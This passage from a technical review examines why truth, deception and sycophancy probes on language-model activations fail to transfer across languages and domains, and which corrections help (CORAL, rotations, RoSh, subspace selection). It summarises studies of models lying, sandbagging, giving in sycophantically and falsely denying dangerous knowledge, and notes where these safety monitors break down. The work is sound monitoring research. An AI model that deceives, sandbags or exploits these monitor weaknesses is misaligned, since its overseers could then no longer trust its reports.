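Mean alignment changes only b. CORAL also changes w, so it can change AUROC unless the target covariance is a multiple of the source covariance. In that case, w′ points the same way as w and only the scale of the scores changes.

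Suppose the first coordinate of an activation carries the signal, with class averages 4 apart and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. The second coordinate is noise with the same standard deviation. An imperfectly trained probe has weights (1, 0.2) and an AUROC of 0.997 in the source language. In the target language, the noise in the second coordinate is ten times as large, and AUROC falls to 0.90. CORAL shrinks that coordinate by a factor of ten, which is equivalent to changing the weights to (1, 0.02), and AUROC returns to 0.997.

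### More dimensions than examples

With 8,192 numbers in an activation, the covariance matrix has about 33.6 million distinct entries. A sample of n texts can vary in at most n − 1 directions, so with 1,000 texts the estimated variance is exactly zero in at least 7,193 directions, even though new texts will vary along them.

Whitening divides by the estimated spread, which makes these directions dangerous. If the source sample has a variance of 4 along a direction and the target sample happens to have none, CORAL multiplies any movement along that direction by √((4 + λ)/λ), which is 2.2 when λ is 1 and 20 when λ is 0.01. A larger λ is safer but corrects less. As λ grows, the two square roots cancel and CORAL approaches mean alignment.

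Sun and colleagues set λ to 1 and found that smaller values gave similar accuracy. But their derivation assumes features with unit variance, and the scale of activations differs enormously between language models. *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) lists the strength of the strongest direction that English and Portuguese activations share. Converted to a covariance, it is about 2 at layer 14 of a small Llama model and about 7,700 at layer 28 of a Gemma model. At least along that direction, adding 1 would change the Llama covariance drastically and the Gemma covariance negligibly.

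Another option is to estimate fewer numbers. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) compares several covariance estimates in a detector for instructions hidden in the documents a model reads. The full matrix did very well on the kind of data it was fitted to and poorly elsewhere. A diagonal matrix, which keeps each coordinate's variance and ignores all correlations, transferred best to all three new datasets, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86. The detector uses the covariance to classify text, not to align two domains, but the estimation problem is the same.

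*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) found that whitening before training improved accuracy on the groups with the lowest accuracy in two image datasets, but gave no significant gain on a text dataset. The whitened probes rely on directions with much less variance than those ordinary probes use. These directions are estimated least accurately from a small sample, so whitened probes are more exposed to estimation error.

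Estimating the covariance from more data does not help if the data is of the wrong kind. In a later chapter, *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Sun, Feng and Saenko (2016) trained object detectors on photographs from one camera and tested them on webcam images. Average precision was 66.5 with statistics from the camera's own photographs, but 37.7 with statistics from 10,000 unrelated photographs. A covariance estimated on Swahili news could similarly harm a probe applied to Swahili chat requests.

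### How prevalence enters the covariance

If Σ is the average covariance within the classes, Δ the difference between the class averages and π the prevalence, the covariance of the whole dataset is

C = Σ + π(1 − π) ΔΔᵀ

The second term is the spread due to the difference between the two class means. Its factor π(1 − π) is 0.25 when half the texts are positive and 0.0475 when 5% are. A change in prevalence therefore changes the covariance, as well as the mean, even if changing the language doesn't shift the activations of either class.

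In the earlier example of a balanced source and a target with 5% positives, the score variance is 5 in the source and 1.76 in the target. Applied to the scores alone, CORAL treats the difference as a loss of spread and stretches the target scores by a factor of 1.69. This widens the gap between the classes from 4 to 6.7 and makes the probabilities too extreme. The probe still flags 42% of the negatives, as it did after mean alignment, because the stretch is centred on the threshold.

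On full activations, the stretch acts only along Δ, so it can also change the probe's direction. If 5% of the source examples are positive and the target is balanced, CORAL shrinks the direction that carries the signal and gives the others more weight. Comparing covariances may not reveal the error. If the classes have equal spread, a change from 20% to 80% positives moves the mean a long way but leaves the covariance unchanged.

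The remedies for the mean also work for the covariance: using known negatives (which removes the ΔΔᵀ term), using parallel texts, or reweighting the source to match the target's prevalence.

### Tests of CORAL

A search for direct tests of CORAL on safety probes found none. (A steering method for language models, *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), shares the acronym but has nothing to do with aligning covariances.)

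*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) is the closest work. It keeps a safety probe's weights fixed when developers update the underlying model, and re-estimates the statistics that standardise the probe's input. This matches the average and spread of each coordinate but not the correlations between coordinates. The probe is also carried across versions of a model, not across languages. The study also finds that modelling the scores requires a change in spread as well as a shift.

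In *TruthPrInt*, Duan, Kong and colleagues (2025) use a method related to CORAL to move a hallucination detector between models that describe images. They centre the activations, scale each to length 1, and find the directions of greatest variance in the training and test data. They then project the training directions onto the test ones. The method needs no labels, and they report that it kept the detector accurate at low false-alarm rates on new models and images, where the unaligned detector transferred poorly. But their detector is a small neural network, and the method aligns only directions. Sun and colleagues point out that with such methods, the distributions can still differ in how much they vary along each direction.

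The evidence from image recognition is mixed. With hand-designed features, CORAL raised average accuracy across twelve domain shifts from 37.8% to 46.7%. With features from a trained neural network, which are more like a language model's activations, a linear classifier with CORAL reached 70.4%, compared with 70.1% for the network itself without adaptation. *SPARC* (2026) applied CORAL from target to source, as one would for a probe that is already trained, in detectors of faulty industrial parts. Image-level AUROC stayed about the same for three detectors and fell for two others. Estimating the covariance from every available normal image, instead of at most eight, made little difference for most detectors, so too little data was probably not the main problem.

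### Identical clouds and a useless probe

CORAL also has a weakness that no amount of data can remove. For any rotation Q, the map C_S^(1/2) Q C_T^(−1/2) gives the target exactly the source covariance, because rotating whitened activations doesn't change their covariance. CORAL omits Q, which amounts to choosing no rotation. With 4,096 coordinates, that choice fixes 8.4 million free parameters that the covariances contain no information about.

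The choice is right when source and target vary along the same axes and changing the language only stretches or shrinks some of them. It is wrong in the following example from Ahmad and colleagues, which omits a third coordinate that is always zero. Four claims, two true and two false, have the English and Arabic activations below. The probe's score is the first coordinate.

| Claim | English | Arabic | Arabic after mean alignment | Arabic after CORAL | Arabic after rotation |
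|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | (2, 1) | (4, 7) | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| True | (2, −1) | (6, 7) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| False | (−2, 1) | (4, 3) | (−1, −2) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) |
| False | (−2, −1) | (6, 3) | (1, −2) | (2, −1) | (−2, −1) |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In Arabic, truth lies along the second coordinate, which the probe does not use. Mean alignment moves the centre from (5, 5) to (0, 0) and changes nothing else. The English variances are 4 and 1 and the Arabic ones 1 and 4, so CORAL doubles the first coordinate and halves the second. The four Arabic points then occupy the same positions as the English ones, but a true Arabic claim sits where a false English claim was, and vice versa, so the probe still performs at chance.

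After centring, a quarter turn clockwise maps every claim onto its translation. A quarter turn anticlockwise with the same other steps would also make the clouds coincide, but AUROC would be 0. Three maps therefore produce the same cloud but AUROCs of 1, 0.5 and 0, and no statistic of the unlabelled activations can distinguish them. Real activations are less symmetrical, so their full distribution may narrow the choice of rotation, though their covariance can't.

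The same weakness appears in Sun and colleagues' formula for linear discriminant analysis, a classifier with weights C_S⁻¹Δ. With CORAL incorporated, the weights become C_T^(−1/2) C_S^(−1/2) Δ. They justify this by assuming that Δ, the difference between the class averages, is the same in both domains. But the formula requires the difference to point the same way after each domain has been whitened with its own covariance. In the example, the two whitened differences are (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are at right angles.

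### What matching distributions can guarantee

Matching more than the covariance doesn't remove the difficulty. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a counterexample in which each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are labeled positive above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are labeled positive below 1½. A rule that labels everything between −½ and 1½ positive classifies both domains correctly.

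Mean alignment shifts each domain by a constant. Here it can add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both distributions become uniform between 0 and 1, so they match exactly. But source positives now lie above ½ and target positives below it, so any label a classifier gives to a number is wrong in exactly one of the two domains. Its error rates on source and target add up to 1, and a classifier that is perfect on the source gets every target example wrong.

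Zhao and colleagues also prove the two-class version of the bound mentioned earlier, under which better alignment raises the minimum error when prevalence differs:

source error + target error ≥ ½ (D_labels − D_features)²

Each D is the Jensen–Shannon distance between source and target, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when D_labels is at least as large as D_features. The bound also covers separate transformations for the two domains, so transforming only the target does not avoid it.

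The bound is loose. With 50% positives in the source, 5% in the target and perfectly matched features, it implies that the combined error must be at least 0.10, whereas simple counting gives a minimum of 0.45, as in the earlier example. When prevalence is equal, the bound is zero, so it is uninformative about the counterexample and the four Arabic claims.

The same paper gives an upper bound that is more informative in this case. The target error is at most the source error, plus a distance between the two feature distributions, plus the rate at which the correct labels for the same point differ between the domains. For the four claims after CORAL, the first two terms are zero and the third is ½, and the probe does misclassify two of the four. Matching the distributions reduces only the second term and can increase the third.

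Matching does help under some conditions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that if each class has the same distribution in source and target after the transformation, a classifier's error rates on the two domains add up to at most twice its error rate on the source's worst class. Matching the target to their reweighted source achieves this if the activation space can be divided into one region per class, with each class staying in its own region in both domains. This condition fails for the four claims after CORAL, because a true claim and a false one share a point. Unlabelled text isn't enough to check the condition, but a few labelled target examples would usually reveal a failure this severe.

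### Fitting a rotation on paired texts

Paired texts provide the information that covariances lack. Let the rows of A be the centred target activations and the rows of B the centred activations of the paired source texts, in the same order. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the distance-preserving matrix R that minimises the sum of squared differences between AR and B. Schönemann's 1966 solution is to compute AᵀB, factor it into UDVᵀ by singular value decomposition, where D holds the singular values, and take R = UVᵀ.

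For the four claims, AᵀB has the rows (0, −4) and (16, 0), and the solution is the quarter turn in the table. The method needs each Arabic claim paired with the English claim it translates, but it needs no labels. As with CORAL, the rotation can be built into the probe, here by replacing the probe's weights w with Rw and adjusting its constant.

A rotation cannot change distances, so it works only if the two languages' activation clouds have roughly the same shape. Kulshreshtha, Redondo-García and Chang tested rotation on an older model in *Cross-lingual Alignment Methods for Multilingual BERT* (2020), using up to 30,000 translated sentences per language. The task was to label parts of a spoken request, such as the destination in a flight booking. For Turkish, rotation raised F1 from 21.2 to 37.4, or to 38.2 when both languages were centred first. For Thai, rotation alone lowered F1 from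 9.6 to 9.1, but rotation with centring raised it to 11.9. They concluded that the Thai and English activations differ in structure, which a rotation cannot correct.

A rotation can match texts across languages better than an unrestricted linear map, even though the unrestricted map can also stretch the activations. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared the two on 36 language pairs. At the layer it examined most closely, the unrestricted map brought activations closer to their partners on average for every language pair. But the rotation made the correct partner the nearest one more often for every language pair, by 11 percentage points on average. A small fitting error is therefore a poor guide to whether a map has kept texts distinguishable.

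### RoSh and the model's own verdict

Ahmad and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of a rotation in current language models. Their method, RoSh, corrects the model's own answer about whether a claim is true, rather than moving an external probe. At up to three layers, RoSh subtracts the language's average activation from the activation at the position where the model is about to answer, rotates the result and adds the English average. The model's later layers then process the changed activation as usual. A claim's score is how much more likely the model is to output TRUE than FALSE as its next word.

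They used 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They fitted the rotations on half the claims and tested them on the other half. All 18 templates in their list are encyclopedic, although they describe the set as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts. Three of the templates (twin cities, shared borders and official languages) supply 73% of the claims. The table gives AUROC on the test claims.

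| Model | English | Other languages, before | Other languages, after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.829 | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.834 | 0.704 | 0.809 | 80% |
| Gemma 9B | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.865 | 69% |
| Mistral 24B | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.878 | 53% |
| Gemma 27B | 0.860 | 0.833 | 0.844 | 42% |
| Qwen 32B | 0.885 | 0.879 | 0.889 | All |
| Llama 70B | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.883 | All |
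| DeepSeek 67B | 0.875 | 0.861 | 0.872 | 80% |
| Average | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.859 | 75% |

AUROC rose in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language and never fell by more than 0.005. The two smallest models account for about two thirds of the total gain. In Llama 3B, Arabic rose from 0.523, close to guessing, to 0.841. In Mistral 7B, Portuguese rose from 0.646 to 0.896, but Arabic only from 0.585 to 0.674. On KLAR, another multilingual benchmark of factual knowledge, the method raised accuracy outside English by an average of 5.6 percentage points across three models with about 8 billion parameters each.

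To find out why models did worse outside English, Ahmad and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for truth in each language. The probes averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 elsewhere, so 0.026 of the original gap of 0.046 reflects weaker encoding of truth. The other 0.021 arose because the model's verdict scored 0.086 below the probe outside English, compared with 0.066 below it in English. (The figures don't add up exactly because of rounding.) The correction reduced the shortfall outside English from 0.086 to 0.051. An invertible map can't add information about truth, so the gain must come from later layers making better use of the existing information.

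The experiment also shows how a shift can change a ranking when later layers process the result. These are the average AUROCs for languages other than English in the control experiments, which gave slightly lower figures for the baseline and the full method than the main results did.

| Change to the activations | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and rotation (RoSh) | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
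| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Random shift of the same length | 0.819 |
| RoSh at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted on scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

The shift alone achieved 43% of the full gain and the rotation alone 74%, so their effects overlap. A random shift of the same length had almost no effect, which suggests that the direction between the language averages matters.

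Scrambling the pairs before fitting the rotation keeps both clouds and both averages the same but matches each claim with the wrong English one. The resulting rotation did far worse than no correction in all eight models. This confirms that the pairing matters, as it does for the four claims. But the scrambled fit is an easy baseline to beat, because a random rotation did about as badly, and either rotation would disrupt the later layers. The shift alone is a harder baseline, and adding the rotation improved on it by 0.019.

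The unconstrained map, a least-squares fit to the same pairs, made the verdicts worse. With 750 pairs and 3,072 to 8,192 coordinates, such a map sets to zero any part of an activation outside the span of the claims used to fit it. That part was at most 1.7% of an activation's squared length, so Ahmad and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the map's distortion of the remaining directions. They report only one strength of regularisation, so a more strongly regularised map might do better.

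Too few pairs also leave a rotation underdetermined. With 4,096 coordinates and 750 pairs, the equally good solutions form a family with 5.6 million free parameters. Ahmad and colleagues refitted the rotations in two models, choosing the solution that turns the unconstrained directions as little as possible, and average AUROC changed by less than 0.001. The choice of solution could matter more for a probe that relies on directions with little variance.

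RoSh still depends on some labels. The rotations need none, but Ahmad and colleagues used labelled claims to choose the layers for each language, trying 12 to 27 candidates and keeping those that ranked the claims best. Applying the right map at the wrong layer did worse than no correction, so these labels contributed a good deal.

They also fixed two of their earlier mistakes. DeepSeek's tokeniser had silently deleted all non-Latin text, so the model's AUROC in Chinese was 0.501. With a working tokeniser, it was 0.855 before any correction. In an earlier draft, they had also attributed the language gap to a nearly right angle between the direction of truth and the direction the model's output layer reads. But the angle was close to 90 degrees in English too, as it is for almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

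### Rotating a probe

RoSh doesn't show whether an English probe would work on rotated Arabic activations, because its probes were all trained and tested within one language. For harmfulness, it is often simpler to train a probe directly in the new language. This works if the pairs are translations of the labelled training prompts, because the labels carry over. A rotation is more useful when the available pairs are unlabelled, such as translated news, though it must then also work for the texts the probe will be used on. For honesty and correctness, good pairs are harder to get, because a model's answers in two languages are seldom translations of each other.

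*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) rotates probes between models rather than between languages or domains. It fits a Procrustes rotation to the weights of truthfulness probes in two unrelated models, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B. The rotation raised the correlation between the transferred scores and the second model's own scores from 0.10 to 0.31, which is still weak. Because the fit used trained probes from both models, the method still needed labels for the second.

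## Moving honesty probes between domains

Translating a request normally preserves its label and produces the paired texts needed for a rotation. Changing the domain does neither, and "honest" may mean different things in the two datasets.

The features that correlate with truth can also change between domains. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) measured the correlation between the truth of simple statements and the probability that Llama 2 70B assigned to them. It was 0.85 for statements that place a city in a country. It was −0.63 for the same statements with "not" inserted, because "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in". Relying partly on a text's probability would therefore help a probe on the first set and hurt it on the second.

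### Ten datasets and what counts as dishonest

Ying and colleagues tested transfer between ten datasets. They built five sets of statements, each covering one type of truth, and added two datasets covering different kinds of lying and three existing honesty benchmarks.

| Dataset | Example or setting | What counts as dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | The number of sides of a triangle | A false statement |
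| Empirical | The boiling point of water | A false statement |
| Logical | What follows from two premises | A false statement |
| Fictional | Who carried the ring in Tolkien's story | A statement that is false in the story |
| Ethical | A short description of an action | A wrong verdict on the action |
| Sycophantic | An expert user proposes an answer to a science question | Dropping the original answer to agree with the user |
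| Expectation-inverted | A prompt to pretend to be a dishonest person | A true statement |
| Insider trading, sandbagging and role-play | The model's own replies where a goal encourages lying | A deceptive reply |

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. In the sycophantic set, the model agrees with the user in both the honest and the dishonest examples, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement. The two kinds of example differ in whether the model's original answer matched the user's.

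The probes were logistic regressions on Llama 3.3 70B's layer 33 activations, averaged over the reply. Each had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of data it was trained on. They also transferred well among the five types of truth. For example, a probe trained on definitional truths had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. Transfer to the three benchmarks was good in some cases and poor in others.

Transfer failed mainly between the five types of truth and the two kinds of lying, sycophancy and expectation-inverted lies. Probes for the five types of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A sycophancy probe scored 0.60 on definitional truths, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. That last score is so low partly because the expectation-inverted set labels true statements as lies, so a probe trained on it tends to flag true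 statements elsewhere. Reversing the probe's sign would raise its AUROC to about 0.72, but only someone who knew what the labels meant would think to do this.

Some of the answers labelled sycophantic may be honest deference to an expert. The user claims to be a professor or a researcher, and the model changed its answer on 8.5% of questions, more often when it had been unsure or wrong at first. But the results were much the same when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so deference probably doesn't explain the whole failure.

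Part of the gap arises when developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed the same difference only when the probes were more strongly regularised. A transfer result for one version of a model may therefore not hold for another.

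### A cosine weighted by the test data

One way to predict transfer is to measure the angle between the weights of two probes, one trained on the source and one on the target. In these experiments, the ordinary cosine of that angle explained 56% of the variation in AUROC. Ying and colleagues explained 98% of it with a weighted version, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

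Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test texts, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the measure is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores.

The weighting matters because test texts barely differ along most directions. Each activation has 8,192 numbers, but Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 200 dimensions. Two probes can have quite different weights in the remaining dimensions and still give almost the same scores.

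Two examples with two uncorrelated coordinates show how far the measures can diverge.

| Variances of the coordinates | Weights of probe A | Weights of probe B | Ordinary cosine | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 0.04 | (1, 5) | (1, −5) | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| 1 and 100 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0.89 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the probes differ only in the second coordinate, which hardly varies, so their scores are strongly correlated even though the ordinary cosine, (1 − 25)/26, suggests that they point in nearly opposite directions. The covariance of their scores is 25 × 1 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 × (−5) = 24, and each probe's scores have a variance of 25 + 0.04 × 25 = 26, so the correlation is 24/26. In the second row, the small weight that only probe B has on the second coordinate dominates its scores, even though the probes look similar.

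Ying and colleagues leave open why AUROC rises almost in a straight line with this measure. A short calculation accounts for much of it. Assume that the test classes are balanced and normally distributed with equal covariance, and that probe B is the best linear probe for them, with class means four standard deviations apart. If probe A separates the class means by d standard deviations, the correlation between the scores is

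r = (√5/4) · d/√(1 + d²/4)

Separations of 0.5, 1 and 2 give correlations of 0.27, 0.50 and 0.79, and AUROCs of 0.64, 0.76 and 0.92. The AUROCs are all within 0.03 of the line AUROC = 0.5 + r/2, where r is the correlation.

The measure can't replace a test on the target, because probe B needs labelled target data, and anyone who has such data can measure the transferred probe's AUROC directly. The measure is more useful for explaining a failure. Since Σ comes from the test set, transfer between two domains can work better in one direction than the other, as with the 0.55 and 0.28 for expectation-inverted lies. Subtracting a mean changes neither the covariance nor the weights, so mean alignment doesn't change the weighted cosine.

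### General and specific directions

A probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each as the best single-domain probe. Two domains may therefore still share a direction even when probes transfer poorly between them. A probe trained on one domain mixes general directions with directions that work only in that domain, and nothing in its training data favours the general ones.

To separate the two, Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations by projection, and trained again on what was left. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading. They then removed the directions shared by all or several domains and trained a probe on each domain separately. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. They conclude that a model has truth directions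 with many degrees of generality, which they call the truthfulness spectrum.

A direction that detects honesty well may not work well for changing it. On 1,024 factual questions, pushing Llama 8B along most of the domain-specific directions slightly increased its preference for right answers over wrong ones, but pushing it along the general direction reduced that preference.

The joint probe had seen labelled examples from every domain in the test, so its success is weak evidence that it would work on an eleventh. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested this harder case in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They added 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration to a benchmark's training data, and tested the resulting probes on four other kinds of lie told by Mistral Small 3.1 24B. Training on all three kinds together was not the best choice for any test set. At the shallower of two layers,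 exaggerations worked best for one test set, fabrications for another and omissions for a third, while the fourth did best with none of the added data. Variety in the training data helps when it covers the target domain, but may not help otherwise.

### When the sign reverses

Marks and Tegmark found a clear case of a reversed direction in Llama 2 13B. They compared statements that one number is larger than another with statements that one number is smaller than another, using spelled-out numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. True and false statements separated in opposite directions in the two sets.

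They attribute such cases to a feature that correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 3 if the sentence names the larger number first and −3 if it doesn't. The second is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. In the "larger than" set, true statements lie at (3, 1) and false ones at (−3, −1), so the difference of means gives a probe with weights (6, 2). In the "smaller than" set, true statements lie at (−3, 1) and false ones at (3, −1). The probe gives the true statements a score of −16 and the false ones 16, so it ranks every false statement above every true one.

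Marks and Tegmark always centre their data, so both sets already have an average of zero and mean alignment would add nothing. The reversal appeared anyway. The probe trained on "larger than" had an accuracy of 7% on "smaller than" in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model, figures that *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares with a baseline that reads only the wording. In the 70B model, the two sets separated along a common direction in a plot of their main axes of variation, but the transferred probe still did little better than guessing.

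Training on both sets removes the problem in the small example. The first number then averages zero for both true and false statements, the weights become (0, 2), and the probe classifies every statement correctly. Training on both sets also worked in the experiments, even when the probes were tested on a different kind of statement. Probes trained on both sets of number comparisons were 97% accurate on statements about the meaning of Spanish words, in both the 13B and the 70B model. Probes trained on statements about cities and their negations were 96% accurate on negated statements about Spanish words in the 13B model and 99% accurate in the 70B model. When trained only on the affirmative city statements, a probe was 75% accurate on their negations in the 13B model and 37% accurate in the 70B model.

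The early-layer reversal that *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found on negated statements has a similar explanation. The study measured one direction that separates true from false the same way in affirmative and negated statements, and another that reverses under negation. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the consistent one for about 10%. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the direction for affirmative statements and the general direction come closer together as models become more capable.

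Deception probes can reverse in the same way. One test set used by Moustafa and colleagues contains replies in which the model falsely denies knowing how to do something dangerous. On this set, their logistic probes had AUROCs of 0.14 and 0.13 at the two layers, and a probe built to separate truth from negation had 0.14 and 0.15. Probes trained on the target reached 0.94 and 0.95, but they read from an easier position, after a follow-up question asking whether the reply was deceptive.

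Reversing the logistic probe's sign would bring its AUROC to about 0.86 on the denials. But on a set where the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, it would lower the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.24 at the shallower layer. On wrong answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions, the right sign depended on the layer, with AUROCs of 0.64 at the shallower one and 0.31 at the deeper one.

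Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a direct fabrication and a false denial in opposite ways. The results would look the same if the probe had instead picked up an accompanying feature, such as a detailed and confident tone. Fabrications may have that tone, but in the denial set, the honest replies that admit the knowledge would have it.

A direction can also change when only the text around a statement changes. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, subtracted the activation for a false answer from the activation for a true one, with and without a passage of context. In four models, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers, but they never fully aligned. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. The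 study measured ordinary angles between vectors for single statements. These vectors include much that is specific to each statement, so the angles may overstate how much a change in context would reduce a probe's performance.

### Choosing directions instead of adding a shift

Ignoring some of the directions that a probe reads changes its weights, so unlike a shift, it can change how the probe ranks examples. It doesn't need a fitted map between the domains, but it does need a way to know which directions to keep.

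In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained deception probes on role-playing scenarios and applied them to sandbagging and to two datasets, Report and Confirm, built on an insider-trading scenario. They standardised all activations with the source averages and spreads, found the 100 directions in which the source activations varied most (the principal components), and trained probes on subsets of these directions.

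To see how well a source-trained probe could do, the researchers first used target labels to choose the subset of components. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, while fitting the probe's weights only on source data. The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average, and they tested the resulting probe on target examples not used in the search.

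Yoo and Skapars then replaced the target labels with a language model acting as a judge. For each component, the judge saw the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how well it would carry over to other settings. No component scored above 6, and they kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs.

| Probe | Use of target labels | AUROC, Report | AUROC, sandbagging |
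|---|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, all directions | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Source-trained, 19 components picked by the judge | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Source-trained, components picked on the target | To choose components | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Target-trained, 100 components | To fit the weights | 0.936 | 0.869 |

No shift could have produced any of these gains. The signal was present in the target domain, but the source probe used the wrong mixture of directions. The Confirm set had less room for improvement, since the source probe scored 0.874 and the target-trained probe scored 0.950.

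Using fewer components was not enough by itself. When Yoo and Skapars took the same number of components in order of variance, the probes did much worse on Report and sandbagging than with components chosen using the target domain. Taking the components with the largest weights in a target-trained probe also failed on sandbagging, where AUROC fell below 0.5. A component that separates honest from deceptive replies in both domains, but in opposite directions, would explain this, because a weight fitted on the source would push the target scores the wrong way.

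The judge closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary source probe and the best subset on Report, but only 25% on sandbagging. These figures come from one model and one source dataset, so they show that directions worth choosing can exist, but not that a judge will reliably find them.

In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) looked for the directions outside the labelled datasets. They had Llama 3.2 3B play 16 characters and answer ten questions about withholding information as each one. Eight characters were deceptive, such as a spin doctor, seven were honest, such as a whistleblower, and one was the default assistant. They averaged the activations over each character's answers, centred the resulting 16 vectors and computed their principal components. The first component cleanly separated the deceptive characters from the honest ones. For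 sycophancy, they did the same with five sycophantic characters, five blunt or critical ones and the default assistant.

They then reduced each example in ten other datasets, five for deception and five for sycophancy, to its position along the first three components, and trained probes on those three numbers. For most pairs of different datasets, these probes transferred better than probes trained on full activations, and the gains were largest where the full-activation probes had transferred worst. Some results got worse when training and test examples came from the same dataset, as expected, because the reduction discards features specific to that dataset. Components built from both sets of characters also improved many transfers between deception and sycophancy.

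The ordinary probes were at a disadvantage because they had to fit thousands of weights to between 84 and 599 training examples. Some test sets were also small. The smallest had 22 examples, and with 11 in each class, an AUROC of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11.

### Removing the offset of a persona prompt

Changing a prompt's format can also produce the kind of offset that a shift repairs. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) studied three hypothesised kinds of sycophancy: warm agreement to preserve harmony, flattery to win approval, and cautious agreement to avoid conflict. They induced each kind in Gemma 2 9B with a persona prompt, using 948 social situations, and trained a probe to distinguish the three. They then tested the probe on 60 new scenarios, 20 for each kind, with no persona prompts. In these, the pressure to be sycophantic came from the situation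 itself.

The persona prompt shifted all the activations by a large common offset. In the uncorrected test, the probe standardised the new activations with the persona statistics, so the offset remained. In the corrected test, Jain and colleagues subtracted each setting's own average from every feature and divided by that setting's standard deviation. The table gives accuracy at six layers, where chance is 0.333.

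| Layer | Transferred probe, uncorrected | Transferred probe, standardised by setting | Probe trained without persona prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.967 |
| 18 | 0.350 | 0.583 | 0.967 |
| 22 | 0.450 | 0.817 | 1.000 |
| 26 | 0.333 | 0.650 | 1.000 |
| 30 | 0.333 | 0.633 | 1.000 |
| 34 | 0.350 | 0.633 | 1.000 |

At layer 22, the correction recovered about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the uncorrected probe and the target-trained one. Accuracy was measured across three classes, so a shift alone could have improved it. The conditions were also favourable because each kind of sycophancy had the same share of examples in both settings, so a difference in prevalence did not distort the averages.

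Jain and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to a rotation or rescaling of the differences between the classes. Their correction already rescales each feature, so a rotation or a change in the correlations between features is the more likely cause. The directions from the overall average to each class had cosines of only 0.08 to 0.12 between the two settings, though ordinary cosines can understate how similarly two probes would score the texts. They don't report results for centring without rescaling, so it is unknown how much of the gain a shift alone would have achieved.

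The correction worked less well when the test included 20 neutral scenarios as a fourth class. Accuracy at layer 22 rose from 0.263 to 0.500, where guessing would give 0.25. The four-class test is closer to a safety monitor's task because it includes cases without sycophancy. The labels also describe the situation rather than the model's reply. For instance, scenarios for the third kind of sycophancy involve a hostile person and a threat of confrontation, so a probe could classify them correctly by detecting the hostility, whether or not the model gave in.

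### Perfect transfer with a shared template

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) reports deception probes that transfer almost perfectly. In one experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave both honest answers and lies about 12 facts each from geography, science and history. A linear probe trained on any one topic had an AUROC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

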